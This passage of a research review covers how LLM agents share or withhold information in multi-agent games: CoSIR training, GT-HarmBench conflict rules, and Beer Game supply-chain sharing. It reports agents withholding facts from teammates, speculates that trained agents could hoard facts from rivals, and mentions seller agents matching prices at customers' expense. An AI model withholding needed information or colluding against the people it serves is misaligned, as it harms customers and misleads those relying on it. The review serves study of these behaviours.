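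Chen and colleagues trained three small models, each acting as all the players in its games, and then tested them on seven other tasks, including HiddenBench, maths problems, and questions that required facts from two documents held by different agents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward based only on the team's final result, which amounts to a pooled reward.

| Model | HiddenBench before | HiddenBench after CoSIR | Average gain on seven tasks, CoSIR | Average gain, team result only |
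|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 75.0% | 4.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% | 71.9% | 3.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% | 40.0% | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |

The gains are modest, but every model improved on every task, and none of the tasks was used in training. Scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than a point. A pooled reward gives every agent a reason to help the team, but the comparison suggests that it may not be enough because it doesn't identify which of an agent's messages helped.

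Chen and colleagues ran HiddenBench with different settings from Li and colleagues, including reasoning before the final vote, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. With the new settings, even the untrained Qwen3-8B almost matched Gemini-2.5-Pro's earlier result.

It is less clear how much the training reduced withholding. The share of private facts that agents mentioned on HiddenBench rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. But when GPT-5-mini judged conversations from three of the tasks, it found withholding in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% afterwards. Agents can mention more facts overall and still leave something out in just as many conversations. The judge found fewer conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input (22.8%, down from 26.3%).

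The count of private facts is also rough. A fact counts as mentioned only if a message contains at least 60% of the fact's main words, so the count can miss paraphrases. This may be why the untrained Qwen3-4B seemed to mention far fewer facts than Qwen3-8B but chose correctly just as often.

### Adding a prize for individual success

CoSIR never makes agents compete, so it is unknown whether they would keep sharing if there were a prize for individual success. A hypothetical game gives some idea of the incentives during training. Suppose three agents play for a single prize, which goes to a random member of those that answer correctly. The sender has a 1/2 chance of being right and each listener has a 1/4 chance, all independent of one another. The sender wins the prize 38.5% of the time if it says nothing, but only 29.2% of the time if its message raises each listener's chance to 1/2.

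By sharing, the sender therefore loses about 9.4% of the prize but earns 1.39, so it gains overall unless the prize is worth more than about 15. To encourage sharing, a developer could keep the prize below that level or increase the reward for useful messages.

If a prize first appears in a prompt after training, the agent no longer earns anything for its messages, so only its trained habits would favour sharing. Those habits may be strong enough in some models but not in others. In Malenfant's game, the prospect of a small loss usually stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from helping, but not Fable 5.

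Training could even make a competitive agent better at hoarding, because an agent that can identify the facts most useful to its teammates can also identify which ones to keep from a rival. Experimenters could test this by putting trained and untrained models into the rating game, with and without a prize for the best individual answer, and comparing which facts they leave out.

### Changing the rules of a conflict

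Even agents that know what others need may have a reason to withhold it. Suppose two agents each hold a fact worth 12 points to the other, and sending a message loses the sender 2 points. If both share, each gains 10, and if neither does, both get nothing. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gains 12. Each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

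*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether different rules help models get out of such conflicts. The benchmark has 1,535 scenarios based on six two-player games, and about a third are prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The main score is how often models choose the actions that give the two players the highest combined payoff. Six models averaged 62% without any intervention.

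The researchers then added text to the prompt describing one of five arrangements:

- messages that bind nobody
- binding contracts
- contracts with penalties
- side payments between the players
- a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each player

All five raised the average score. Contracts had the smallest effect, 3 points, and the mediator had the largest, 31 points. Gains also varied by model, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

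With the mediator, the average score was 93%. To reach that, the models must have cooperated in at least 78% of the prisoner's dilemmas, even if they made no mistakes in the other games. They seem to have cooperated because the mediator advised it, since a recommendation doesn't change the payoffs and a purely selfish player would ignore it. Such advice is useful if agents trust the mediator, but its effect may not last if some of them discover that they gain by ignoring it.

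Two of the arrangements backfired in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash. Contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models often went straight after reading that the other driver would swerve. The contracts were described as binding, but the models could still choose either action. In the public goods game, by contrast, the program enforced punishments by deducting tokens from the punished agent.

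### Making information visible

CoSIR is meant to make agents more willing and able to share, and the arrangements in GT-HarmBench are meant to make them cooperate, but both leave the final choice to the agent. A program can instead show agents what they need to know, whether or not the others would have told them. Li and colleagues did this by having a program attach each agent's facts to its first message.

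*LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with agents that each tried to minimize their own costs. The agents played the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer order stock from each other along a chain. Goods take time to arrive, and each firm pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders.

Small changes in demand can grow as they move up the supply chain. Suppose customers who used to buy 4 units now buy 8. The retailer orders 12, which is 8 to meet the new demand and 4 to refill its shelves. If the wholesaler mistakes this for lasting demand, it orders 12 plus the increase of 8 in the retailer's orders, or 20. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 36. A wholesaler that could see the retailer's sales would know that customers wanted only 8.

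Jiang and colleagues compared five arrangements: no sharing, sharing along the whole chain, and sharing between only one of the three pairs of neighbours. They ran each arrangement 32 times for 20 periods with groups of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B agents. Sharing significantly reduced the variation in orders, and sharing between just two neighbours helped about as much as full sharing.

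They don't report the size of either effect, so it is unclear how close the "comparable" effects are. They list significance levels for comparisons between models, not between arrangements. For example, DeepSeek's orders varied less than Llama's in all five arrangements. Replacing two of four Llama agents with stronger models also made the orders vary less, so the agents' ability mattered as well as what they could see.

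This worked without goodwill because the experimenters decided what the agents could see, and each agent used that information to cut its own costs. The agents weren't rivals, since one firm could save money without another losing any. Under a relative reward, an agent could use the same information to harm its neighbours.

More visibility can also be harmful. Anthropic's seller agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices at their customers' expense, and hiding model names stopped agents from splitting into factions. Developers therefore have to decide which facts to reveal and to whom.

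A program also can't reveal information it doesn't have. It can copy stock levels or the facts in an agent's prompt, but if an agent has worked out that a supplier is about to fail and hasn't written this down, the other agents will find out only if that agent tells them.
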